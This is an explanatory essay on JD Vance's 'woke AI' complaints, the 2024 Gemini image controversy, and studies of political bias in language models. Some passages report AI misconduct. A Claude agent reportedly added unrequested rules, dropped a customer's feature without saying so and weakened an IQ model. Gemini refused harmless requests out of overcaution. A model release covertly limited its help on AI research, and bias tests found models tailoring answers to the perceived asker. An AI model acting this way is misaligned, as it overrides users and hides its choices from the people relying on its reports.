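# JD Vance on "woke AI" and ideological bias in AI systems

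## The Gemini controversy of 2024 and Vance's first response

Since early 2024, when he was a Republican senator from Ohio, Vice President JD Vance has argued that AI companies build left-wing views into their products, and that this gives a few large firms an unhealthy hold over what Americans read and think. People who share this complaint use the term "woke AI" for systems that they say favour progressive views, especially on race and gender. As vice president, Vance pledged in Paris in February 2025 that the Trump administration would "ensure that AI systems developed in America are free from ideological bias", Fortune (2025) reported.

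Most Americans first heard of Vance through his 2016 memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*, but he had also worked in the technology industry as a venture capitalist. Between Yale Law School and politics, he worked first at a fund co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel and later at his own firm, Narya Capital. According to 404 Media's *AI Maxers Thrilled with Trump's Vice President Pick JD Vance*, Narya's money came from Thiel, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Vance won his Senate seat in 2022 with Donald Trump's backing, and Trump announced him as his running mate on 15 July 2024, as Putterman wrote in *JD Vance is Trump's VP pick* (2024).

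### The kind of system at issue

A language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text of its own, in effect by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models. An image generator learns from billions of captioned images which visual features tend to go with which words, then creates pictures on request. Both kinds of system pick up patterns from their source material, including stereotypes.

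Developers then shape how a model behaves and what it refuses during post-training, a later stage of training, much of which is called fine-tuning. They can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. A political tilt can enter through the training data, post-training or the system prompt. To correct it, a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but filtering billions of training examples takes far more work.

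### What Gemini did

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, X users began sharing its images. In examples from a Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News, a request for a portrait of an American founding father produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Fox Business' *Ohio senator demands Google 'breakup' amid Gemini debacle* reports that when Fox News Digital asked for a picture of a white person, Gemini replied that it could not help because the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes".

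Some of the text answers were stranger. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, shared one in which Gemini would not say whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done society more harm. In another, Gemini declined to confirm that Hamas is a designated terrorist organisation, a question that ChatGPT answered. Both examples later appeared in a Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2024).

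Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024, the day after complaints surged (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*), but the controversy continued. *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*, a 2025 article in The New York Sun, describes Gemini's launch as the moment that gave conservatives their symbol of "woke AI".

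The screenshots don't establish how often Gemini behaved like this. Before the shutdown, a Washington Post reporter asked it for images of a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, among others, and got white people. Some critics therefore overstated the problem when they claimed that Gemini would only draw non-white people. But the historical errors and the refusals were real, and Google did not dispute them.

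### Google's explanation

The fullest account came on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google. He named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone in any country asked for, say, a football player or a person walking a dog, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the images of the founding fathers. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had started to treat harmless requests as sensitive, which explains its refusals to draw white people.

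Raghavan did not describe the tuning, and Google would not answer the Post's questions. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, suggested two ways it might have worked. Google might have added hidden words to the user's request, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or the system might have generated ten images, ranked them by skin tone and shown the top four. Neither method would have required changing the underlying model, and the first had a precedent in OpenAI's July 2022 adjustment to its own image tool, DALL-E, which varied race and gender when users did not specify them.

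The controversy had a real problem behind it, which is that image generators exaggerate demographic patterns unless developers correct for this. The Washington Post had found that Stable Diffusion XL, a freely downloadable image model, drew only non-white people when asked for someone receiving social services, although 63 percent of American food stamp recipients were white.

The best evidence that Google did not mean to rewrite history is that Gemini also drew Black and Asian Nazi soldiers, as Brown (2024) pointed out in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*. It is hard to think of a progressive cause that those pictures would serve, and they look like the product of a crude rule that ran on every request. But the rule was deliberate. Somebody at Google decided what a picture of "a person" should look like when the user had not said, and that is a choice about values. Critics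 were entitled to ask who makes such choices, and why nobody had tested the tool on historical figures such as George Washington before release.

Raghavan's post is about images, with only a general warning that Gemini's text can be unreliable on hot-button topics. He did not discuss the Hitler answer, though excess caution could well account for it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and, according to Michigan Public (2024), promised structural changes and better testing before launch.

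### "Break this company up"

Vance responded in early March 2024, in an interview with Maria Bartiromo that Fox Business reported. He called Google "one of the most dangerous companies in the world" and accused it of forcing left-wing bias on the country. He said undecided voters would be searching for Donald Trump and Joe Biden right before voting in the coming presidential election, and that a company with Google's politics should not control what they found. He proposed breaking Google up and expected support from the left as well.

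The Gemini controversy gave Vance a new reason to call for government action against big technology firms, which he already supported. In 2021 he filed a brief supporting a lawsuit by Ohio's attorney general that sought to have Google declared a public utility, Roll Call reported. He also praised Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for her antitrust cases against big technology firms.

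The Gemini failure was a less direct reason than Vance made it sound, because his worry was about search and the failure was in a chatbot. Raghavan had stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google Search, and Vance gave no example of a slanted search result in the remarks that Fox Business published. The failure did show that Google could release a visibly slanted product and notice only when people outside the company complained. Vance's worry would readily apply to chatbots if voters took their questions to them instead of to search engines.

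### The letter to Pichai

On 3 June 2024 Vance joined two other Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming and Mike Lee of Utah, in writing to Pichai. The letter was much milder than the interview. The senators wrote that Gemini's outputs "appear to misrepresent objective facts or refuse to acknowledge widely accepted truths", cited the founding fathers, the pope, Hamas and the Hitler question as examples, and thanked Google for its quick work on the images. They mainly objected that Google had still made no public statement about the text answers, a fair complaint given what Raghavan's post covered.

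Seven sets of questions followed. The senators wanted to know:

- whether Google had known of the faults before release, and which decisions had led to them;
- whether it would put "factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints" in training and fine-tuning;
- how it squared its silence on the text answers with its stated commitment to responsible development;
- how it protected personal data, and whether it trained models on users' conversations;
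- how content deals with networks such as Reddit affected what its models learned;
- whether it was paying publishers to run AI-written stories, and what it would tell users about its models' limits.

The press release, the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), uses the word "woke" in its headline and says that Gemini's outputs "intentionally disregard" historical facts "to align with woke ideology". The signed letter does not use the word. It asks how the outputs came about and makes no such claim about intent.

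The senators acknowledged "the challenges inherent in developing complex AI systems that always reflect ground truth" ("ground truth" is the machine-learning term for the correct answer against which one checks an output), so they asked only that Google's systems get "observable, irrefutable and objective facts" right. That standard works for the founding fathers, and for Hamas, since the US government publishes its list of terrorist organisations. It does not work for Hitler and the memes, because Gemini's error there was one of moral judgement, which no reference book would have corrected. That case is still easy, because nearly everyone agrees on the right answer. There is no such agreement on abortion or taxation, and the senators' standard does not help with those topics.

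### Open source as the cure

Vance proposed his other remedy, open source, during an argument between investors. On the first weekend of March 2024, Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla were arguing over whether companies should release powerful AI models to the public or keep them closed, using the Manhattan Project as a comparison (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). In a reply to Khosla on X, Vance granted that AI carried risks, named left-wing bias as one of the biggest, and offered open source as the solution. In this debate, "open source" usually means open weights, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up the finished model and anyone can then download, run and retrain it.

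Many people have since attributed that remark to the wrong occasion. When Trump picked Vance in July, technology enthusiasts on X celebrated his appearance at the 11 July Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy, and one of them credited him with the sentence "The solution is open source." VentureBeat could not verify the quotation from the transcript. The official record, *Senate Hearing 118-732*, shows that Vance mentioned neither open source nor political bias at the hearing. The sentence fits his reply to Khosla and probably came from it.

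Vance did talk about regulation at the hearing. He said he worried about chatbots helping predators to reach children. But he also noticed that the chief executives who warned Congress of terrible dangers tended to run companies already ahead, and he feared that rules written under their pressure would work "to the advantage of those incumbents". His witness, Mr Reed, who spoke for small software firms, agreed that companies with large compliance departments behave this way. The link to bias is indirect. If safety rules keep newcomers out, the public is left with the models of the firms Vance distrusts.

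### What each remedy could do about bias

Breaking up Google would reduce the number of products through which any one company could spread its bias, and separating search from the chatbot would directly address Vance's fear about undecided voters. It would not remove the bias itself, because the successor companies could keep the same staff and data and tune their models exactly as before. OpenAI complicates the case for a break-up because it was never part of Google, yet it had adjusted its image tool in much the same way two years earlier, and conservatives had been accusing ChatGPT of giving liberal answers since its release. If several independent firms lean the same way (the research on whether they do is discussed later), creating more firms may well produce more models with the same bias.

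Open source addresses the problem more directly, because it lets outsiders redo the post-training and write their own system prompt. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its Llama models openly, compared a diverse set of AI assistants to a free and diverse press. Brown, writing in a libertarian magazine, agreed that competing chatbots were the best answer to bias and wanted the government to stay out. Users who can retrain a model, or who have access to someone else's retrained version, don't have to accept Google's choices about how to depict people.

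But most people will never retrain a model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* summarised Vance's support for open weights, and a reader objected in the comments that an off-the-shelf open model comes with its publisher's guardrails, and so with whatever bias the publisher put there. Making a model open also doesn't remove bias from its training data, as Stable Diffusion XL showed. And the undecided voter in Vance's example will use whichever assistant is already on their phone. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a broader criticism in a piece for the AI Now Institute (2026). She argued that open source offers "rhetorical reassurance" against the concentration of the AI industry and cannot deliver what its supporters promise.

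Open-source AI can also help China, which Vance regards as "the biggest threat" to the United States, in the words that ChinaTalk quoted. Wright (2024), in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs' Populist*, noted that by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's own account most of China's homegrown models were built on Llama. Wright thought that Vance's backers helped to explain his position, since Thiel, Musk and Andreessen all had a stake in open-source AI or had championed it. That may be right about the motive, but it has no bearing on whether the remedy works. Jon Lieber of the Eurasia Group gave a more charitable reading in GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions*. He saw Vance as fundamentally opposed to centralised power, which would make breaking up Google and opening the models consistent aims.

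Breaking up Google and opening model weights are less consistent with the letter to Pichai. A market full of open models would include left-wing ones, right-wing ones and some that are wrong about history, and someone who trusts competition has to accept them. The senators wanted Google's own model to be accurate, which neither measure would ensure.

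## Vance's argument, from Paris in 2025 to Alabama in 2026

### The Paris speech

Vance, by then vice president, returned to the subject at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, a year after the Gemini episode. He said that AI "must remain free from ideological bias" and that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). This was the third of his four points. He also wanted American AI to remain the world's gold standard, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off, and promised a policy that favoured workers.

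Vance returned to bias about nine minutes into the fifteen-minute speech. He said governments, businesses and nonprofit groups had used AI to advance "downright ahistorical social agendas". His two examples, both from image generators, were a black George Washington and female American infantrymen in the First World War. People laughed at this now, he said, but they should remember the lesson. He pledged that the administration would keep American AI free of ideological bias, and said AI would never restrict citizens' right to free speech. "We can trust our people to think", he said, and to debate one another in an open marketplace of ideas.

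The pledge goes beyond the factual accuracy the senators had asked of Google, because it also covers disputed political questions. Vance didn't say how the government would keep it. The administration later applied the idea to the AI that federal agencies buy, which is a much smaller task.

Earlier in the speech, Vance had attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. He accepted that governments should stop predators from reaching children online, but thought it quite different to keep an adult "from accessing an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation". That objection is hard to reconcile with his own pledge of unbiased AI, since a government that promises this also has to decide which answers are acceptable.

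### From the products to their makers

By 2026 Vance was talking less about odd pictures and more about the people and culture behind AI. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reports a podcast interview with Bryce Crawford, a Christian broadcaster, in which Vance said he sensed "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. He said a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable, and he called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic".

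These remarks are better evidence of Vance's unease than of what AI developers believe. Lotz suggested that the ceremony might have been a 2025 funeral that fans held for Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model from the AI company Anthropic. If so, it would be poor evidence of the company's outlook. But the interview brought religion into a complaint that had until then been about politics and history.

Vance joined the two on 1 December 2026 in a speech at Samford University, a Baptist-affiliated school in Birmingham, Alabama. The Republicans had just suffered a historic defeat in the midterm elections, and Vance was weighing a run for president in 2028, according to PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026). Most of the speech was about the party's future. In the passage on AI, he used "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI, including today's chatbots.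 He did so because Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use that term in place of "AI", according to Molloy's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026).

Vance said the creators of virtually every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He asked of the machines, "who do they answer to?", and said that without accountability to the American people, their creators would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat" and every response, and filter what people saw. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), carrying a report by the Indian news agency ANI, also quotes him as saying that people worried about robots taking their jobs in future were ignoring a robot that was trying to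 take away their free speech now.

Vance warned that unless Congress legislated free-speech protections for the AI era, the next Democratic president would preside over "the worst censorship problem in 250 years of American history", according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a comparison of news coverage. Neither report describes any provision of such a law.

### The argument step by step

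Vance has never set his case out formally, but the two speeches fit together as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who build nearly all the powerful AI models share an outlook that is secular in religion and progressive in politics.
2. That outlook enters the answers their models give.
3. A few such models increasingly stand between Americans and information, so the makers' outlook filters what people learn.
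4. Filtering of this kind threatens free speech.
5. Government must therefore act, and Congress should pass a law.

Some of Vance's argument depends on measurement, especially whether models lean left and by how much. The next section covers that research, but much of the argument can be judged without it.

### Whether the makers share an outlook

Vance's first premise has some geographic support. Many leading American AI companies are headquartered in or near San Francisco, one of the most Democratic and least churchgoing parts of the country. People who live and work together may fail to notice an assumption they all share. This could happen without anyone planning it, and it would explain how a product like Gemini's image generator passed a company's internal checks.

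Vance's wording is much stronger than that. He said "virtually every" powerful model and used "extremely" twice, but the reported passages contain no survey or other figures to support either. "Creators" could mean the founders, the thousands of employees, the contractors who rate answers during post-training, or the investors, who include Thiel and Andreessen, both backers of Vance's own venture firm. The description also doesn't fit foreign developers. In Paris, Vance had accused hostile foreign powers of using AI to rewrite history and censor speech, and he presumably did not think they were doing so to advance American progressive politics.

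Calling a chatbot secular is a different charge from calling it progressive. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to save a marriage, and it recommends a counsellor and better communication without mentioning God. A devout Christian may well see a worldview in that answer, while an atheist would probably see none and would object if the chatbot recommended prayer to everybody. Developers have to choose some default, and none will look neutral to both. They could let the user choose, or have the chatbot ask about the user's beliefs first, but a law that required more religious answers would run into the First Amendment's ban on establishing a religion.

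### How an outlook would get into the answers, and the Musk exception

The Gemini images remain Vance's best evidence that developers' choices affect what users see. During post-training, developers also decide what counts as a good answer, so it would be surprising if none of their values influenced the model's answers.

The word "embed" suggests intent, but a model trained on slanted text could lean left even if its makers were conservative. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid politics, since they want customers from both parties. An unintended slant would be harder to fix than a deliberate one, because the company's staff would have to judge when they had corrected it enough.

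Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, is an awkward case for Vance. Parker Molloy, writing in The New Republic, objected that Vance had made an exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it", meaning the one AI maker known to have pushed his politics into a model's answers. Read literally, Vance exempted Musk only from the description "secular and progressive", and did not say that Musk keeps his views out of Grok. But if Molloy is right about Musk's conduct, it supports Vance's second premise better than anything Vance cited, because it shows that an owner can put a worldview into a model. It also makes the exception hard to defend, because if the danger is that unaccountable owners decide what millions of people read, it applies to conservative owners too. Exempting Musk makes Vance's complaint look like an objection to whose politics are put into the models.

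### The homeowner's security system

Vance gave one example at Samford. He said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had "recently" rewritten a homeowner's security system "so that it couldn't report on the race or the ...". The example suited his argument because police ask for those details, and a system that withheld them would put concern about stereotypes ahead of the owner's safety.

But it is not clear that this happened. The published remarks give no name, place or date, and Semblen found that news outlets repeated the claim "without further detail". A search of news coverage found no earlier report of it. Vance may have heard about it in a private conversation or read about it on social media, so the absence of a report doesn't show that he made it up, but outsiders currently can't check the claim.

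"Rewrote" could describe several different events, and which one happened would matter a great deal. Claude can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks such as writing and changing software with little supervision. It would be alarming if Claude had removed a working feature that the homeowner wanted without mentioning it. If the homeowner had asked for a new system and Claude had left race out of the first draft, one further request might have fixed it. Claude might also have said openly that guessing race from dim night-time footage is unreliable.

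A better-documented dispute had begun a few days earlier. Jake Kozloski, the founder and chief executive of the dating company Keeper AI, complained on X that Claude was undermining features he was building to filter matches by race and IQ. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, quotes him as saying that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had deliberately sabotaged a model that estimated IQ. Kozloski then posted what he presented as proof that the Claude agent had seemed to agree to add the racial policy, then removed it without telling him.

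Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesman, responded on 27 November to a wave of such complaints, many about AI research. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work", he wrote. Writing about the reports in general, he said "some" looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during a long task. He said users could tell Claude to review and remove such rules, and that Anthropic was working to reduce the problem in future models.

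No source connects the Keeper dispute with Vance's example, and Pearl's article, which appeared three days before the Samford speech, mentions neither Vance nor home security. The dispute does show that a Claude user has reported a similar kind of incident, which makes Vance's story somewhat more plausible but adds no documentation for it.

Overcaution may explain why an agent sticks to a rule, but not why it came up with that rule instead of, for instance, one that gave skin tone more weight. Most likely, training had made Claude wary of sorting people by race. Anthropic could reasonably defend that wariness, and some users were uneasy about Kozloski's product for the same reason, but it is still a value, and it got into the software without the customer's agreement.

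The value is less obviously a progressive one. If Kozloski's account is right, the Keeper agent removed race when a customer had asked for it, and many conservatives believe in ignoring skin colour. Gemini had added race to pictures without being asked. In both cases the software overrode the user, and someone could object to that without knowing anything about its makers' politics.

Anthropic had earlier done something like this deliberately. In June 2026 it released a model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that limited the quality of its help on certain AI research tasks and that, in the company's words, "will not be visible to the user". After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction had nothing to do with left or right, but it shows that a company can do what Vance worries about and weaken answers on a chosen subject without telling users.

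### A few products between people and information

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shares Vance's third premise. He warned in September 2026 that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the statement, in which Altman ranked this danger beside losing control of AI altogether. Altman runs one of the companies that Vance has in mind, so he is unlikely to be exaggerating the danger to hurt them.

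Chatbots also differ from the search engines Vance worried about in 2024. A search engine returns a page of links, so a reader can see when newspapers disagree, while a chatbot usually gives a single answer in its own words. If the answer leaves out the best argument on one side, the reader may never learn that the argument exists.

However, Altman was talking about one company with one very powerful system, while Vance was describing a market with several. People can put the same question to a second chatbot, or ask the first one for the opposing case. As with a break-up of Google, though, a second chatbot helps only if it leans differently. Vance's "every search, every chat" is also an overstatement, because much of what people ask chatbots concerns recipes, spreadsheets or broken code, where a worldview makes little difference.

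His Paris appeal to trust the people is in tension with this premise. If Americans can take in information and think for themselves, a slanted chatbot should not alarm him so much. The best reply on his behalf is that people can only weigh what reaches them, so he can trust their judgement and still worry about their sources. That reply is much stronger if all the big models leave out the same things.

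### Whether a slanted chatbot threatens free speech

At Samford, Vance promised that no robot would take away Americans' right to speak freely. This doesn't work as a legal claim, because courts apply the First Amendment to every level of government but not to private companies. A company doesn't violate anyone's constitutional rights when its chatbot refuses to write an essay against immigration, just as a newspaper doesn't when it turns down an article.

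The First Amendment may even protect the company from the kind of law that Vance seems to want. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts, the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

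The Supreme Court has not settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as its maker's speech. Nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, whereas newspaper editors choose what to print. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that left its moderation decisions to AI would still be expressing anything of its own. If not, Congress will have more room to regulate chatbots. But the more Vance insists that developers deliberately express a worldview through their models, the more those models' answers look like constitutionally protected speech.

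Vance could fall back on an idea from 2021, when he supported Ohio's attempt to have Google declared a public utility. The law can require a utility to serve everyone on equal terms. The comparison works well for refusals of service, such as a company banning customers for their politics, but less well for the content of answers. A telephone company carries its customers' words, whereas a chatbot composes its own, and a duty to serve everyone doesn't determine what it should write.

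Vance's claim makes more sense if "free speech" means a value rather than a legal right. A society with perfect constitutional protections can still have poor public debate if a handful of firms decide what most people get to read. Chatbots also affect speakers directly, because many people now use them to write. If a model readily drafts a speech for one side but responds to the other's request with a lecture, the first side has an advantage. This is a reasonable concern whichever side gets the worse treatment, but it leaves open whether government is the right body to address it.

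### Whether government can guarantee neutrality

To enforce a promise of unbiased AI, an official has to decide whether particular answers are biased. To judge an answer about raising the minimum wage, for instance, the official has to decide which arguments a fair answer must include, how much space each should get, and whether economists' opinions should count for more than voters'. Vance told the Europeans that a government should not make this kind of judgement about political content.

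Testing pairs of requests removes some of the judgement, but not all of it. The official would ask for an essay in favour of gun control and another against it, and check that the model put equal effort into both. Nobody would have to decide which essay is right, but someone would still have to choose the pairs. An essay defending the result of the 2020 election and one claiming that Trump won it look symmetrical, but people who disagree about that election will also disagree about whether a model should treat the two alike.

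A law could require companies to publish their system prompts and post-training rules, so that users could see the companies' choices. It could also require an agent to tell the user whenever it departs from an instruction. That second rule would cover the Keeper case and, if it happened as Vance described, the security system, without anyone having to decide whether ignoring race is progressive. Such rules might still be challenged in court because they compel disclosure, but they would not let the government decide what answers AI systems should give. They also wouldn't deliver what Vance promised in Paris, since a company could disclose its slant without removing it.

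Another kind of law would forbid government officials to press AI companies to suppress opinions. Vance's warning about the next Democratic president best fits this kind of law, because it treats a future White House as the censor. The First Amendment already forbids officials to coerce companies in this way, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), though a statute could add penalties or make officials disclose their requests. Such a law would be the easiest to defend on free-speech grounds, but it would do nothing about developers who put their own views into their models, which is what most of the AI passage at Samford was about.

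### A new law from an opponent of regulation

Vance has long been suspicious of AI regulation, and he said so again less than three months before asking Congress for a law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the industry should slow down to give companies and governments time to deal with the dangers, and Altman also acknowledged serious risks. Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) noted that he did not name the companies or explain what hidden aim he suspected.

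In Paris he had been clearer about the motive, repeating his point from the 2024 Senate hearing that safety rules can favour the companies already ahead. That suspicion is reasonable, although a rule that serves a company's interests can still be a good one.

These statements don't commit him to opposing every law. His Paris complaint was about "excessive" regulation, and in the September exchange he said that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules. He can also point out that AI companies were not asking for a free-speech law, so his suspicion about their motives doesn't apply to such a law. To that extent, the two positions are consistent.

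A strong neutrality law could create the same problem Vance criticized in Paris, where he complained that European privacy rules burdened small firms with "endless legal compliance costs". A company that had to prove its model was politically neutral would need testers, lawyers and records of its training decisions. Google could afford these far more easily than a start-up could, so the law would protect the large incumbents whose influence Vance wants to reduce.

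A law that let the executive branch decide what counts as ideological bias would outlast the administration that wrote it. Vance expects a Democratic president to censor, and the law would give that president a legal means of doing so. An official in that administration could find bias in a model that described abortion as killing, or in one that gave too much room to doubts about climate policy, and order the company to correct it. Vance could prevent this only by asking for a law too weak to enforce his own idea of neutrality.

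## What counts as political bias in a model, and what tests have found

### Four kinds of bias

People use "bias" for at least four faults in a model's answers. The model may get a fact wrong in a way that suits one side. It may refuse a request from one side and grant the equivalent request from the other. It may slant an answer through what it includes, what it puts first and which claims it hedges. Or it may state a political opinion as its own.

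The Gemini outputs of 2024 were of several kinds. The pictures of the founding fathers were factually false. Gemini's refusal to draw a white person was an unequal refusal if it would draw people of other races on request. So was its silence about Hamas, if it would have confirmed that other groups were on the same list. The answer about Hitler and Musk's memes differs from the rest because Gemini's mistake was to withhold an opinion. A developer who trains a model never to take sides should expect more answers like that one. Gemini did not argue for a left-wing policy in any of these examples, though Vance's phrase "embed their worldview" would suggest that to most people.

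The categories are harder to apply when the parties dispute the facts. Suppose a user asks whether immigrants who are in the United States illegally commit more crime than people born there. Most states don't record the immigration status of the people they arrest, so researchers rely heavily on Texas. Most studies of the Texas records have found lower rates among illegal immigrants, though critics reply that Texas fails to identify some illegal immigrants. A flat "yes" would contradict the better evidence, a flat "no" would overstate it, and giving both positions equal space would mislead the user about which position the evidence favors.

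The most accurate answer is probably no, as far as anyone can tell, though there are real gaps in the data. Many Republicans would hear that as a Democratic answer. An accurate answer about the safety record of nuclear power can likewise sound Republican to many Democrats. Federal purchasing rules require both "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and a developer may have to choose between them in cases like these.

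### Political questionnaires

Researchers first measured bias by giving models the quizzes that people take to find out their own politics. The most popular, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Models usually scored as left-libertarian.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that the exact scores meant little. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such an instruction, four of the ten models tested never gave a usable answer, and models mostly replied that they had no personal opinions. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but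 disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten phrasings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

Those models are long out of date. Röttger and colleagues tested two of them for the effect of rewording, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every phrasing, although their distance from the center varied.

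A newer experiment found a different weakness in bias tests, which is that a model's answers can change with who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put Pew Research Center survey questions to six models from five companies. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the researchers opened each question with "As a conservative Republican", and rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when they used "As a progressive Democrat".

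Törnberg and Schimmel think the models partly tailored their answers to what a presumed academic questioner would like to hear. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. But this can't fully explain the answers, because they moved only slightly to the right when the questioner was identified as "an ordinary American" or a retiree. An ordinary user who mentions no politics would probably get the left-leaning default. A conservative who does mention politics would get quite different answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of one worldview in "every chat".

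### Asking people to judge

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall that used human ratings instead of quizzes. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but partisan suspicion alone can't explain the result, since Democrats saw one too.

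Raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with four times the slant of Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives figures for two models, with negative numbers indicating a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17 and leaned left on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, leaning left on six topics and right on three, and showed no slant on the other 21.

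None of the companies ran this study, and it tested the kind of answers users read. Its weakness is that it measures perception, so raters may see slant in a true statement or miss it in a false one, as Hall acknowledged. That matters less for a question like the death penalty, where people mostly disagree about values. One model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw the answer as left-leaning. Instructing the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, and users trusted those answers more.

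### Matched requests from opposite sides

Testers can also score a model's responses to paired requests, like the gun control essays described earlier. For example, one user might ask for an essay arguing that voter ID laws protect elections, and another might ask for one arguing that they keep eligible people from voting.

As an invented example, suppose the model's essay against the laws has 600 words and four pieces of evidence, while its essay in favour has 250 words, one piece of evidence and two warnings. A grader compares the essays for depth, engagement and evidence, and marks the pair as uneven. If the grader marks 88 of the test's 100 pairs as even, the model scores 88 percent for even-handedness. The score would be the same whether nine of the 12 uneven pairs favoured the left and three the right, or the reverse, because it measures how often the model treats the two sides evenly,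 not which side it favours.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

Anthropic was testing its own model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, but it scored two competitors higher and published the prompts and grading instructions. As a second grader, GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92 percent of the pairs. Llama's low score is the least certain, because the two graders disagreed most about it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, while the other models had theirs,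 so the comparison with GPT-5 may be a little unfair.

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which OpenAI had published a month earlier, tested only OpenAI's own models. It used about 500 questions, with five versions for each topic ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for refusals, one-sided coverage, personal opinions, and language that dismissed or inflamed the user's view. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

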